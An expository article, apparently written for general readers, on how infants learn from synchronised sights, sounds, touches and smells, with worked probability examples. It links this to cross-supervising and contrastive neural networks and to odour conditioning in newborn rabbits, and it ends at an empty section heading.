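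In a 1981 experiment on how sound affects infants' attention, Bahrick, Walker and Neisser projected two films on top of each other, one of a moving Slinky toy and one of a hand-clapping game, and played the soundtrack of only one. Then they showed the films side by side in silence. The infants looked more at the film that had had no sound, as though it were new to them. In a follow-up, their preference for a film that really was new was just as large, so they had apparently ignored the film without sound when the two were shown together.

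### The hammer experiments

In their main experiments, Bahrick and Lickliter tested whether redundancy also helps infants learn a rhythm. They showed five-month-olds a video of a red hammer tapping on wood. Each rhythm had four strikes with one pause among them and lasted about two seconds, followed by a rest of the same length. The rhythms differed only in where the pause fell.

A trial ended when the baby looked away for a second and a half, or after 60 seconds. The researchers repeated one rhythm until the baby's looking time had fallen by at least half on two trials in a row, a decline called habituation. They then gave two more trials with the same rhythm, followed by two test trials. If a baby looked longer during the test trials than during the two trials before them, it had probably noticed a change.

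In the first experiment, 16 infants saw and heard the hammer during habituation, then saw it in silence at the test. The rhythm changed for half of them. It stayed the same for the other half, to check whether losing the sound was enough to renew their interest. The second experiment presented the rhythm through sight or hearing alone. The third presented it through both, but started the soundtrack at a random point so that the taps and the strikes did not coincide. Each condition had eight infants.

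| During habituation | At the test | Average change in looking |
|---|---|---|
| Sight and sound in step | New rhythm, sight only | +5.3 seconds |
| Sight and sound in step | Same rhythm, sight only | −2.9 seconds |
| Sight only | New rhythm, sight only | −0.6 seconds |
| Sound only, with a still picture of the hammer | New rhythm, sound only | +1.1 seconds |
| Sight and sound out of step | New rhythm, sight and sound out of step | −1.5 seconds |

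Only the increase in the first row was statistically reliable (p = .012), and it was larger than the change in each of the other conditions. Infants who had seen and heard the hammer in sync recognised the change by sight alone, while infants who had only seen the hammer did not. The third experiment makes it unlikely that two senses help merely by giving the baby more stimulation, because the infants in it received just as much.

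Fatigue does not explain the failures. At the end of each session, the researchers showed a toy turtle whirring its arms, and infants typically looked at it for at least four times as long as they had looked at the hammer after habituation.

With only eight infants in each condition, the lack of a reliable response is weak evidence that infants cannot detect a change, so the differences between conditions matter more. Two things complicate those differences. In the first experiment, the infants who would see the new rhythm had by chance lost more interest in the hammer than the control infants, which left them more room to recover. But the infants in the third experiment had lost about as much interest and did not recover. Infants also watched the synchronised hammer for a total of 152 seconds before the test, compared with 91 to 123 seconds in the other conditions with a new rhythm. Bahrick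 and Lickliter adjusted for this statistically and the advantage remained, though such adjustments are imprecise in small groups. If redundancy works by holding attention, the extra looking may be part of how it helps.

Five-month-olds can perceive rhythm. Other studies have found that infants under six months notice simpler changes through one sense alone, and Bahrick and Lickliter chose difficult rhythms so that any advantage of using two senses would show. They expected this advantage to shrink with age and with easier rhythms, much as the help from the mother's smell does.

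Later work suggests that the benefit may come from things changing together, even when they reach the baby through only one sense. Bahrick (2015) found that two-month-olds detected a change in the hammer's tempo better when a sound accompanied the strikes, and also when another visual event, such as a flashing light, kept time with them.

Infants do not always prefer to look at what matches a sound. In *Infant attention to rhythmic audiovisual synchrony is modulated by stimulus properties*, Cirelli, Talukder and Kragness (2024) played a rhythm to 8- to 12-month-olds beside two videos of a tapping finger, only one of which kept time with it. The infants showed no overall preference. Nava and colleagues describe an experiment in which five-month-olds' brains responded more strongly to a woman saying "hi" when her voice and face were out of sync, probably because this was unfamiliar. Infants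 can therefore notice synchrony without looking longer at it, so the lack of a preference in a looking test does not show that they missed it.

### From timing to a particular voice and face

Newborns already detect some timing relations between speech and faces. In *Newborns’ Sensitivity to the Visual Aspects of Infant-Directed Speech*, researchers reduced a talking face to moving points and lines. They showed newborns two of these displays, in which the same face spoke different sentences, and played one of the sentences aloud. Nearly all the newborns looked longer at the matching display. The two displays had the same features, so the babies must have used the movement.

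Nava and her co-authors report that newborns can match a monkey's call to the face of the monkey making it, though they have never seen one before. Infants lose this ability by the end of their first year, as they become better at telling one human face or voice from another. The breadth of the early ability suggests that it depends more on general properties such as timing than on knowledge of people.

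Timing could teach a baby which voice belongs to which face. When the mother speaks, her lips move in time with her words, and this match draws the baby's attention to her face. While looking, the baby also takes in her hairline and the pitch of her voice, which have no perceivable relation to each other. After enough repetitions, either can remind the baby of the other, even when she is silent or out of sight. A visitor who stands beside her without speaking gets less of the baby's attention, so the baby is less likely to link the mother's voice to the visitor's face.

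*How do human newborns come to understand the multimodal environment?* (Streri and de Hevia, 2023) cites an experiment by Slater and colleagues in which newborns learned to associate a coloured line at a certain angle with an arbitrary spoken syllable, but only if the line and the syllable appeared in synchrony. Bahrick and Lickliter cite similar results with older infants. Gogate and Bahrick found that infants at first link a word to an object only when someone moves the object in time with the word. Hernandez-Reif and Bahrick found that infants learned which colour or pattern went with which shape only when they could feel the shape while seeing it.

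By five to seven months, infants can match faces and voices by the speaker's age, gender and emotion. Learning relations like these takes experience, since a baby has to find out what older people or men tend to sound like.

But if synchrony draws infants' attention to timing, it may draw attention away from details that only one sense conveys, such as the features of a face. *Intersensory redundancy impedes face recognition in 12-month-old infants* (2023) reports that synchronized sight and sound made one-year-olds worse at recognizing faces. This seems to conflict with the earlier findings that newborns learn a face better when it talks. Perhaps newborns need the voice to draw them to the face, while one-year-olds look at faces anyway and the voice distracts them from the features. Testing this explanation would require using the same faces at both ages.

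### Calculating whether two cues have one source

Synchrony and a shared location are evidence that a sight and a sound have a common source, and we can use probability theory to calculate how strong that evidence is. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) did this for an observer who sees a flash and hears a sound at the same moment and has to judge whether they came from the same place.

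The observer's senses are noisy, so even a single source will usually seem to be in slightly different places to the eye and the ear. The observer therefore compares two explanations. Let p be the probability, before seeing or hearing anything, that a sight and a sound share a source. Let L₁ be how probable the two sensed positions are if there is one source, and L₂ how probable they are if there are two. Bayes' rule then gives:

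Probability of one source = p × L₁ / (p × L₁ + (1 − p) × L₂)

Suppose vision has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2° and hearing has one of 8°. Sources are most often straight ahead, at 0°, and their positions have a standard deviation of 15°. Before any observation, one source and two sources are equally likely, so p is 0.5. The observer sees the flash at 0° and hears the sound at 5°.

A flash at 0° is equally probable under both explanations, so the comparison depends only on the sound. If there is one source, the flash locates it to within about 2°, and hearing adds an independent error of 8°. The squares of independent errors add, so the sound's perceived position should have a spread of about 8.2° around 0°. If there are two sources, the flash gives no information about the sound's position. The spread then combines the 15° spread of usual sound positions with the 8° hearing error,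 and the square root of 15² + 8² is 17°.

A narrow bell curve is higher than a wide one near the middle and lower further out. At 5°, the curve for one source has a height of 0.040 and the curve for two sources 0.022, so one source is 1.8 times as likely as two, a probability of 0.64. If the observer hears the sound at 25° instead, the heights are about 0.0005 and 0.0080. Two sources are then 16 times as likely as one, and the probability of one source falls to 0.06. Two sources become more likely than one when the gap exceeds about 11°.

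The result also affects where the sound seems to be. In the 5° case, the best estimate of the sound's position is 3.9° if there are two sources and 0.3° if there is one, because sight is much more precise than hearing. An observer who weights these estimates by their probabilities places the sound at 1.6°. This is the ventriloquist's illusion, in which a voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth.

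Körding and colleagues tested whether people behave this way by presenting 35-millisecond flashes and bursts of noise at five positions, 5° apart, to 19 students, who reported where they saw and heard them. The model, which has four adjustable quantities, accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the students' averaged answers. It predicted them far better than a model that always merges sight and sound, and better than one that never does. The fitted errors were 2.1° for sight and 9.2° for hearing, close to those in the example, but the fitted starting probability of a common source was only 0.28. Using that value lowers the 0.64 in the example to 0.41.

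The model also explained an odd result from another group's earlier experiment. When people reported that a light and a sound had separate sources, they tended to point to the side of the sound away from the light, as if the light had pushed the sound away. This pattern can arise without any push, because people mostly report separate sources when random error has already made the sound seem far from the light, so those trials are a biased sample.

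Körding's team fitted the model to adults, but the calculation also suggests why infants would depend on timing. If hearing in the example had an error of 16° instead of 8°, the probability of one source would be 0.57 for the sound at 5° and 0.44 for the sound at 25°, so location would be almost no help in telling whether a sight and a sound belong together. Rhythm provides repeated evidence. If each tap that coincides with a strike of the hammer is twice as likely under one source as under two, and the taps are independent, four taps make one source 16 times as likely as two, a probability of 0.94. A baby would get much of this benefit without calculating anything if its nervous system responded more strongly to things that change together.

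### Combining the senses develops late

The adults in these experiments judged whether a sight and a sound had the same source. The more likely this seemed, the more they combined the two, weighting each in proportion to its precision. Children take years to combine sights and sounds this way reliably.

Gori, Del Viva and colleagues (2008), in *Young Children Do Not Integrate Visual and Haptic Form Information*, asked children aged five to ten which of two blocks was taller. The children looked at the blocks, felt them, or did both. At every age, they needed about twice as large a height difference to judge by touch as by sight. An ideal observer weights each sense by the inverse of its squared error, so it would give sight about four-fifths of the weight and touch one-fifth.

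On some trials, the child saw a block 3 millimetres taller than the 55-millimetre standard while feeling one 3 millimetres shorter, or the reverse. No child noticed the mismatch. With a seen height of 58 millimetres and a felt height of 52, the ideal estimate is 56.8. Five-year-olds gave touch between 60 and 80 per cent of the weight, which puts their estimate at about 54. When they used both senses, they were no more precise than with touch alone, and only half as precise as with sight alone.

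Young children do not rely mainly on touch in every task. When the children judged an object's slant instead of its height, five-year-olds relied almost entirely on sight, even though the two senses were about equally precise. On both tasks, children came close to the ideal between the ages of eight and ten.

Gori and colleagues suggest that young children use one sense to calibrate the other. As a child's fingers lengthen and its eyes grow further apart, the same block produces different sensations, so the child needs a standard to correct them against. A 6-millimetre disagreement between eye and hand is a teaching signal, and averaging the two estimates would discard it. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since a brain could average the estimates and still keep track of the difference between them.

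If children learn to judge size by eye with the help of touch, those who cannot handle objects normally should be poor at it. Gori, Tinelli and colleagues tested this in *Impaired visual size-discrimination in children with movement disorders* (2012). Children with movement disorders of the arms and hands judged size by sight less well than other children their age, but judged orientation about equally well. Because they judged orientation normally, a general problem with sight or attention is an unlikely cause, but the condition that impaired their movement could also have affected their perception of size directly.

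Results from other experiments conflict about which sense dominates and at what age. *Visuo-haptic processing of unfamiliar shapes* (2023) describes one in which six-year-olds judged size entirely by sight, and only older children took account of touch. *The influence of intersensory discrepancy on visuo-haptic integration* reports that six-year-olds handle a conflict between sight and touch much as adults do. The age at which children combine senses also depends on the task. *Multisensory-Based Rehabilitation Approach* cites evidence that children aged four to twelve combine sight and sound when judging position, but that the gain in speed from having both is still immature at eight and reaches adult levels only at about 15. Nava and her co-authors describe a 2021 study by Ronga and colleagues that found signs of integration in newborns' brain activity when a sound occurred near a hand the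 researchers were touching.

Infants may learn from co-occurring senses before they can combine them well, because a child can use one sense to correct another as soon as they treat both as information about the same thing. The five-year-olds in the block experiment took the block they saw and the block they felt for a single object, even though they combined the two cues badly.

### Matching what the hand felt to what the eye sees

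In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who knew shapes by touch, would recognise them by sight on first being able to see. Recognising by sight a shape known only by touch is a hard test of whether infants perceive shape through several senses from the start, because the touch and the sight come one after the other and so can't be linked by happening at the same time.

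For decades, the most influential evidence that young infants can match a shape they have felt to one they see came from an experiment by Meltzoff and Borton (1979). One-month-olds sucked a smooth or a knobbly dummy for 90 seconds without seeing it, then looked longer at a large model of the shape they had sucked. Maurer, Stager and Mondloch (1999), in *Cross-Modal Transfer of Shape is Difficult to Demonstrate in One-Month-Olds*, tried three times to repeat the result, with 96 infants in all. In the third attempt they followed the original procedure, except that they added a second trial with the models swapped. On the first trial, 18 of 32 infants looked longer at the matching shape, where chance would give 16.

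They also found a likely source of error. In their first experiment, half the infants looked at the same side more than 80 per cent of the time on both trials, regardless of which shape was there. Meltzoff and Borton had given each baby only one trial, so the matching shape might by chance have been on the favoured side too often. Maurer and colleagues could not show that this had happened, and their own samples were too small to rule out a slight preference for the matching shape. But two other groups had already failed to find the effect, and FORRT's *Intermodal matching by human neonates*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the later attempt as a failure.

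*Learning and Intermodal Transfer of Information in Newborns* claimed the same ability in babies 12 hours old. The babies controlled the pictures by sucking, and the researchers inferred how long they looked from how long they sucked. Maurer's team set the result aside because babies often suck less when something holds their gaze.

The evidence for matching between hand and eye is better, but the matching has odd limits. The newborns could recognise by sight a cylinder or prism they had held, but only if they had held it in the right hand, and they could not recognise by touch a shape they had seen. If the two senses represented shape in the same way, recognition should work in both directions. Sann and Streri found in 2007 that it does for texture, using smooth and beaded cylinders. Streri and de Hevia suggest that newborns see a shape all at once but feel it in pieces, because they squeeze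 an object instead of tracing its outline. Most of these experiments come from one group, so independent replication would be as valuable here as it was for the experiments with dummies.

Richard Held and colleagues tested Molyneux's question with newly sighted children in India in 2011. The five patients were 8 to 17 years old and had been blind from birth with treatable conditions, four with cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Within two days of surgery on the first eye, they took a test with 20 pairs of large, simple shapes like toy blocks. They examined one shape and then picked it out from a pair. They were right 98 per cent of the time by touch alone and 92 per cent by sight alone. When they felt the first shape and then looked for it in the pair, they scored 58 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

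The children could see the shapes well enough to tell them apart, so poor eyesight alone does not explain the failure. But they had lived for years by touch and hearing, and a link that exists at birth might fade without visual experience. Held's result shows that long experience of touch is not enough for someone to recognise a shape by sight, but it does not settle what a baby can do on its first day.

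Three of the children took the test again with new shapes, one of them only five days after the first test. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reports that they then scored about 80 per cent. Nobody had trained them between the tests. The simplest explanation is that they had been seeing things as they handled them, and had learned which edges and corners looked the way they felt. Held and colleagues raise the possibility that practice in seeing was enough, without touching the same things at the same time. To test this, researchers could compare learners who receive matching sights and touches with learners who receive the same sights and touches unmatched, which is impractical with children but easy with artificial networks.

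## Networks in which one sense teaches another

With artificial networks, researchers can choose which sights and sounds occur together, then test each sense alone. In the 1990s, a few researchers used this control to show that two networks with different inputs can train each other without labels.

### Depth, cows and vowels

In 1992 supervised learning was the standard way to train a network. Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton thought it implausible that perception develops this way, because supervised learning needs an external teacher. In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, they gave small networks different parts of the same scene and adjusted the networks so that their outputs agreed. They suggested that the inputs could also come from vision and touch, though their simulations used only vision.

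A random-dot stereogram is a pair of dot patterns, one for each eye. Each pattern looks like noise alone, but the dots sit slightly further left or right in one than in the other, and the size of the shift depends on the depth of the surface. Each network received a patch from the left pattern and the matching patch from the right. Its neighbour received the adjacent pair of patches, where the dots were different but the depth was nearly the same. The networks' outputs could agree only if both networks computed the depth, and they learned to do so with no built-in knowledge of a third dimension.

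A larger version also learned to predict the depth at one place from four neighbouring places. Becker and Hinton report in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities* that, on smoothly curved surfaces, it learned weights of −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131 for the four neighbours. The ideal weights are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167.

Virginia de Sa, then at the University of Rochester, applied the idea to categories in *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data* (1994). She observed that the sight of a cow often comes with a moo, though not with the label "cow". Two networks, one classifying the picture and the other the moo, can each use the other's output as a substitute label.

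In her first test, both networks received measurements of ten spoken vowels, recorded from 75 speakers, and whenever one network received an "a", so did the other. They classified 60 per cent of the vowels correctly at the start and 76 per cent after training on each other's answers. De Sa then changed the pairing, so that an "a" in one network might always come with an "i" in the other. Accuracy rose to 79 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a similar network trained on the true labels. The new pairing helped because two vowels that were hard for one network to tell apart now often came with two that were easy for the other. Sight and hearing complement each other in the same way. For example, "m" and "n" sound alike, but the lips close only for "m".

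### Learning syllables from lips and sound

Four years later, de Sa and Ballard used real speech and lip movements in *Category Learning Through Multimodality Sensing* (1998). They filmed one man from the tip of his nose to his chin as he said "ba", "va", "da", "ga" and "wa" 118 times each. They trained the networks on 98 recordings of each syllable and tested them on the other 20. For each recording, one network received 216 numbers describing the sound, and the other received 125 describing the movement of the lips.

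Each network contains a set of prototypes, which are typical patterns, and each prototype has a class number from 1 to 5. The network gives a new pattern the class of the nearest prototype. The border between two classes therefore runs halfway between neighbouring prototypes of different classes, and moving the prototypes moves the border. Training goes as follows:

1. In each network separately, the algorithm moves the prototypes to where patterns are common.
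2. It gives the same class number to sound prototypes and lip prototypes that are often the nearest match at the same time. The numbers themselves are arbitrary.
3. It presents the sound and the lip movement of one recording. If the sound network answers "class 3", the algorithm treats 3 as the correct answer for the lips. When the lip pattern lies near a border between class 3 and another class, the class 3 prototype moves towards the pattern and the other prototype moves away. Patterns far from such a border change nothing.
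4. It does the same in the other direction, with the lip network's answer as the correct answer for the sound.
5. It updates the class numbers. A sound prototype that keeps occurring with lip patterns of class 5 will eventually switch to class 5.

The algorithm repeats the last three steps for one recording after another. They reduce the proportion of recordings on which the two networks disagree, which it can measure without knowing a single correct answer. Step 3 is a standard supervised rule with the other network's answer in place of the label, so de Sa and Ballard could compare their networks with identical ones trained on the true syllables. These are the percentages of test recordings that each network classified correctly, where guessing would give 20:

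| Training | Sound | Lips |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 56% | 66% |
| All steps, without labels | 93% | 80% |
| Same network with true labels | 96% | 83% |

The sound network became far more accurate than the lip network that had trained it. After training, each network also worked alone. De Sa and Ballard never merged sound and vision into a single estimate, so their result supports the idea that infants can learn from co-occurring senses years before they combine them well.

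They propose that connections between the sensory areas of the brain carry teaching signals of this kind. This is easier to imagine with their algorithm than with most others, because each network needs only the other's final output, not a detailed error signal for every connection. *Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks* (2025) builds on a similar hypothesis, that interactions between brain areas could underlie learning without labels.

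The researchers did give the system some help, though. They told it that there were five classes, and they lined up the picture with the sound by filming a clapperboard before every ten syllables and finding the clap in the video by eye. The networks therefore never had to discover which movement went with which sound, whereas an infant has to work this out from synchrony. The method worked less well in a preliminary test with several speakers, but even a lip network trained with labels got only about 60 per cent right on that task.

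### Why an unreliable cue can replace a label

An example shows how a network can learn from a teacher that makes mistakes. A baby's mother is present half the time. The baby detects her smell with probability 0.9 when she is there and 0.1 when she is not. It detects a visual feature, such as the dark edge of her hair, with probability 0.8 when she is there and 0.3 when she is not, since other people have hair too. The baby cannot check whether she is there, but it can learn to predict the smell from what it sees.

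The feature appears on 55 per cent of occasions: 40 per cent with the mother and 15 per cent without her. So when the baby sees the feature, the probability that the mother is present is 40/55, or 0.73. When the baby doesn't see it, the probability is 10/45, or 0.22.

With the feature, the probability of the smell is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, which is 0.68. Without it, the probability is 0.28.

| | Feature seen | Feature not seen |
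|---|---|---|
| Probability of the smell, which the baby can learn | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Probability that the mother is present | 0.73 | 0.22 |

The mother's smell is a noisy label for her presence, meaning one that is sometimes wrong. Its errors pull the learned probabilities towards one half but not past it, so a baby that predicts "smell" whenever the probability exceeds one half makes the same decision as one that knows the true probability that she is present.

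This depends on two conditions. One is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the mother is present, detecting the smell doesn't change the probability that the feature will appear. When she is present, for instance, the baby detects both with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Without this condition, the calculation of 0.68 would be wrong.

The other condition is that the smell's two error rates are equal. It misses the mother 10 per cent of the time when she is there and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when she is not. De Sa and Ballard show that equal error rates leave the border between two classes exactly where true labels would put it. If a blocked nose lowered detection from 0.9 to 0.6, the learned probabilities would be 0.46 and 0.21. Both are below one half, so the baby would never predict that its mother is there.

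Unequal errors can be corrected, however. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) shows that a noisy label remains usable as long as the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to less than 1. With the blocked nose they add up to 0.5. If the learner relabels a random 23 per cent of the "no smell" occasions as "smell", both error rates become 31 per cent, and the learned probabilities become 0.59 and 0.39, again on either side of one half. A learner that does not know the error rates can try relabelling different percentages and compare the results on separate data.

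Blum and Mitchell proved a theorem about examples with two "views", such as a picture and a sound. They assume that either view is enough to identify the category, that the views are conditionally independent given the category, and that the category can be learned from the second view despite random errors in the labels. Under these assumptions, the learner can start with a weak predictor based on the first view. The predictor only has to give a positive answer reasonably often, and the examples it marks positive must be noticeably more likely than average to belong to the category. Its answers serve as noisy labels for learning from the second view, and with enough unlabelled examples the learner can reach any accuracy short of perfection. A newborn's response to a smell it knows from the womb could be a weak predictor of this kind.

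They also used the method, which they called co-training, to pick out course home pages from 1,051 web pages of university computer science departments. One classifier used the words on the page and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Both started with only 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the few new pages it was most confident about and added them to the shared training set. When the two classifiers were combined, their error rate fell from 11.1 to 5.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from the page classifier, whose error rate fell from 12.9 to 6.2 per cent, while the link classifier's fell only from 12.4 to 11.6. Blum and Mitchell suspect that the few words in links hold too little information for the link classifier to do better.

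Few real pairs of views are likely to meet the independence condition exactly. Blum and Mitchell point out that if it held, unlabelled examples alone would narrow the possible answers to four: the correct classification, its exact reverse, "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. They treat this as a reason to doubt that the condition holds for web pages.

### A blanket that smells of the mother

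Suppose a blanket that smells of the mother is in the cot half the time, whether or not she is there. When the blanket is in view, the baby detects her smell with probability 0.9. The blanket's pattern therefore predicts the smell better than the edge of her hair does, since the probability of the smell given the hair is 0.68 when the blanket is away. But when the baby sees the blanket, the mother is present only half the time. A baby that learned from smell alone would put the blanket in the same category as its mother, and more experience would only make it more certain.

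The smell and the pattern both come from the blanket, so they are correlated whether or not the mother is present, and conditional independence fails. A baby that also learned from sound could use the mother's voice to tell her apart from the blanket. De Sa and Ballard report that adding more senses improves their method.

In *Sensory Modality Segregation*, de Sa tested what happens when the condition fails. She divided the sound measurements from the syllable experiment into two halves and moved one half to the lip network. A network trained with true labels could identify about 90 per cent of the syllables from either half alone, and a supervised lip network did much better with the extra measurements. But when the two networks trained each other, the lip network did worse with the extra measurements than when de Sa discarded them. She found the same in all but one of the divisions she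 compared.

Measurements of the same sound rise and fall together for many reasons besides the syllable. If both networks receive part of the sound, their outputs can agree by tracking how loudly the man was speaking instead of what he said. Lip movements and sound have less in common apart from the syllable, so they teach each other better. De Sa suggests that the brain may limit the connections between its sensory areas partly for this reason.

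A small unofficial re-run of the stereogram experiment, cybertronai's *Random-dot stereograms (Imax)*, ran into the same problem. When neighbouring patches shared some dots, the networks could produce matching outputs from those dots without extracting depth, so the programmers gave each patch its own dots. Even then, in five runs, the two networks' outputs correlated at 0.89 or higher with each other but only at 0.58 to 0.80 with the depth. In one run, they tracked the size of the shift but not its direction.

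### When both networks always give the same answer

Two networks that output "class 1" for every input never disagree. An algorithm that only reduces disagreement can therefore end in this useless state, which researchers call collapse. Becker and Hinton found that collapse usually happens when training only minimises the squared difference between the two outputs.

They avoided it by rewarding agreement relative to variation. Their score is half the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of the two outputs' sum to the variance of their difference. If the outputs vary equally but independently, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. The score rises when the outputs vary a lot from one input to the next but stay close to each other. Constant outputs have no variance, so they score nothing.

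To avoid the constant answer, De Sa and Ballard relied mostly on a good starting point. The clustering in the first step usually puts the borders near the right place, and small adjustments then lead to the nearest point where disagreement stops falling. They also fixed the total strength of the connections into each class, which makes it harder for one class to absorb all the prototypes. But in a simulated problem with two classes centred at −0.5 and 0.5, the correct border was a stable stopping point only while the standard deviation within each class stayed below about 0.6. With more overlap, only the constant answers were stable.

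Contrastive learning makes collapse costly by requiring the networks to tell pairs apart. The usual loss, which Emara, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Not All Pairs Align*, works on a batch of B video clips. Let aᵢ be the sound of clip i and vᵢ a picture from the same clip. A sound network Fₐ and a picture network Fᵥ turn their inputs into lists of numbers of equal length. The similarity sᵢⱼ between sound i and picture j is the dot product of Fₐ(aᵢ) and Fᵥ(vⱼ), which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The loss is:

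L = −(1/B) × Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The first sum runs over all the sounds in the batch, and the second over all the pictures, including the right one. The smaller the temperature τ, the more a small difference in similarity matters. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the correct picture for sound i. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1 for every sound. Training uses the average of this loss and the same loss with the roles of sounds and pictures swapped.

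If the networks' outputs are constant, all similarities in a batch of four clips are equal, so each picture gets a probability of one quarter. The loss is then log 4, or 1.39, which is no better than guessing. If matching pairs instead have a similarity of 2 and all other pairs 0, with a temperature of 1, the correct picture gets a probability of 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

Contrastive learning also needs no fixed number of classes, because it arranges sounds and pictures by similarity instead of sorting them into numbered groups. But if two clips in a batch show barking dogs, the loss penalises the networks for matching one dog's bark to the other dog's picture. Contrastive learning also doesn't stop the networks from relying on the blanket, because the blanket's look does help them pick out the right smell.

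### Large models and the captions behind them

Researchers were slow to apply cross-sensory training to deep networks. *Self-Supervised Learning by Cross-Modal Audio-Video Clustering* (2020) uses clusters of similar sounds as labels for the videos they came from, a method closely related to de Sa's. But in the same year, Zaadnoordijk and colleagues noted that most deep networks were still trained on one kind of data. Contrastive learning spread first with pictures and text. According to *WAVE* (2025), the milestone was CLIP in 2021, soon followed by ALIGN, which was trained on more than a billion image-text pairs.

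Training on sound and video has since reached a similar scale. In *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning*, Vyas, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's PE-AV on roughly 100 million clips. The model learns to match sound, video and several kinds of caption in ten pairings. It raised the best accuracy on VGGSound, a sound-recognition test, from 36.0 to 47.1 per cent without training on that test's categories.

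Software, rather than people, wrote the captions for the 100 million clips. Two existing programs described each soundtrack, a third model scored how well each description fitted, and another program described the pictures. A language model then merged the results. The scoring mattered because the soundtrack descriptions were sometimes wrong. For a video of a steam train, one program correctly described chugging and a whistle, while the other described someone using a wrench on a typewriter. Vyas and colleagues then used a first version of PE-AV to help write better captions, and added about five million examples from existing datasets. Human labels still entered the training indirectly, because captioning programs learn from recordings that people have described. The researchers also found that adding more pairings improved the results. PE-AV's performance is therefore weak evidence about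 how much sight and sound could teach each other without words.

Emara and colleagues question whether sight and sound in ordinary videos match well enough to be treated as pairs. In one of their examples, a man swings a golf club while a male voice talks about something else. The standard loss pulls this picture and sound together as strongly as it would a barking dog and its bark.

Their remedy is to give poorly matched clips less weight. They took 100,000 clips, each with five machine-written captions of the pictures and five of the sound. A language model compared the two sets of captions and scored how well they matched, from 0 to 1. Training starts with all clips at full weight, then reduces the weight of the worst matches first. The golf clip scored 0.23, so it would eventually count for less than a quarter as much as a perfect match. The weighting improved the matching of sounds to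 pictures for all three contrastive methods they tried.

Other researchers had trained networks on every pair of sights and sounds, then used the networks' similarity scores to give less weight to poorly matched pairs. Emara and colleagues object that such networks have already learned to treat mismatched sights and sounds as matches. Their method avoids this circularity but relies on language.

An infant has no captions, but timing gives it a cue to which sights and sounds belong together. The golfer's swing does not move in time with the voice, just as a silent visitor's face does not move in time with the mother's words. Emara and colleagues' networks cannot use this cue because they receive a single still picture with each soundtrack. Networks that receive moving pictures could, and some models of infant learning are built to use changes over time. *Computational modeling of early language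 learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) describes networks that predict what comes next within each sense and also predict the internal state of one sense from that of another. The same approach would extend to smell and touch, though far fewer paired recordings exist for them.

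## Reflexes that teach newborn animals what to approach

A reflex can help a hungry newborn learn what to approach, which it cannot learn just by matching sights with sounds. If an animal already responds to something that reliably comes from its mother, it can learn to respond to other things that occur at the same time. Rabbits are the clearest example, because a single chemical triggers one of their reflexes, and researchers can buy and dilute it.

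### The pheromone in rabbit milk

A mother rabbit visits her nest once a day, for three to five minutes. Her newborn pups cannot see or hear, and a pup that fails to find a nipple must wait a day to try again. The review *Breastfeeding, bonding, and olfaction* suggests that the mammary pheromone, a compound in rabbit milk (2-methylbut-2-enal), evolved because of this pressure. A pup that smells it sweeps its head quickly from side to side and then grasps with its mouth.

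*Got milk?* (2004), a commentary on the compound's discovery, reports that pups ignored 20 other volatile components of rabbit milk and 20 further odorants. The compound works in different rabbit breeds but not in closely related species. *Spontaneous brain processing of the mammary pheromone in rabbit neonates* reports that pups make the searching movements at birth, without having learned them in the womb or during delivery.

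*A Pheromone That Rapidly Promotes Learning in the Newborn* (Coureaud and colleagues, 2006) showed, in tests on more than 950 pups, that the pheromone also helps pups learn new odours. After one short pairing with the pheromone, an odour that had meant nothing to the pups triggered the searching movements by itself. This worked from birth, and a pup could learn several odours one after another. Smelling the pheromone was enough for the pups to learn, although biologists had supposed that sucking was the main reward for this kind of learning.

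The experiment is an example of classical conditioning, as in Pavlov's work with dogs, which salivated at food and later also at a sound that had come with it. Here, the pheromone is the built-in trigger, and searching and grasping are the response. After being paired with the pheromone, the neutral odour becomes a learned trigger for the same response.

In *Odour learning concentration influences concentration range of conditioned response in newborn rabbits* (2025), Coureaud, Hjeij and colleagues put five pups in a box and held a cotton pad 2 centimetres above them for five minutes. The pad carried 8 millilitres of a solution containing the pheromone, at 10 micrograms per millilitre, and one of two new odours, ethyl isobutyrate (fruity) or ethyl maltol (caramel). A day later, an experimenter held each pup in one hand, with its head free, and placed a glass rod dipped in the new odour half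 a centimetre from its nostrils for ten seconds. The experimenter did not know how strong the solution was.

Different groups of pups learned the odours at different concentrations. Depending on the group, the fruity odour triggered searching in 77 to 100 per cent of the pups that had learned it, and the caramel odour in 65 to 95 per cent. These rates did not differ reliably from the rate for the pheromone itself.

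The pups had to smell the pheromone to learn. When the researchers made the fruity odour 100 or 1,000 times as concentrated as the pheromone, untrained pups did not react to the mixture, apparently because the fruity odour masked the pheromone. None of the 14 pups that spent five minutes with such a mixture responded to the fruity odour the next day, though all of them still responded to the pheromone.

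The results at the lowest concentrations are hard to believe. Pups apparently learned the fruity odour at 10⁻²² grams per millilitre, or about one molecule in every 2 millilitres. The whole pad would have held about four molecules for five pups, and the drop on the rod the next day would usually have held none. Coureaud and colleagues say they cannot explain this. They made fresh dilutions in new vials for each session and ruled out an effect of test order, but traces of odour carried from one dilution to the next still seem more likely than pups detecting an odour with no molecules present. This doubt doesn't affect the results at ordinary concentrations, which many earlier experiments support.

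### Linking two odours before the pheromone arrives

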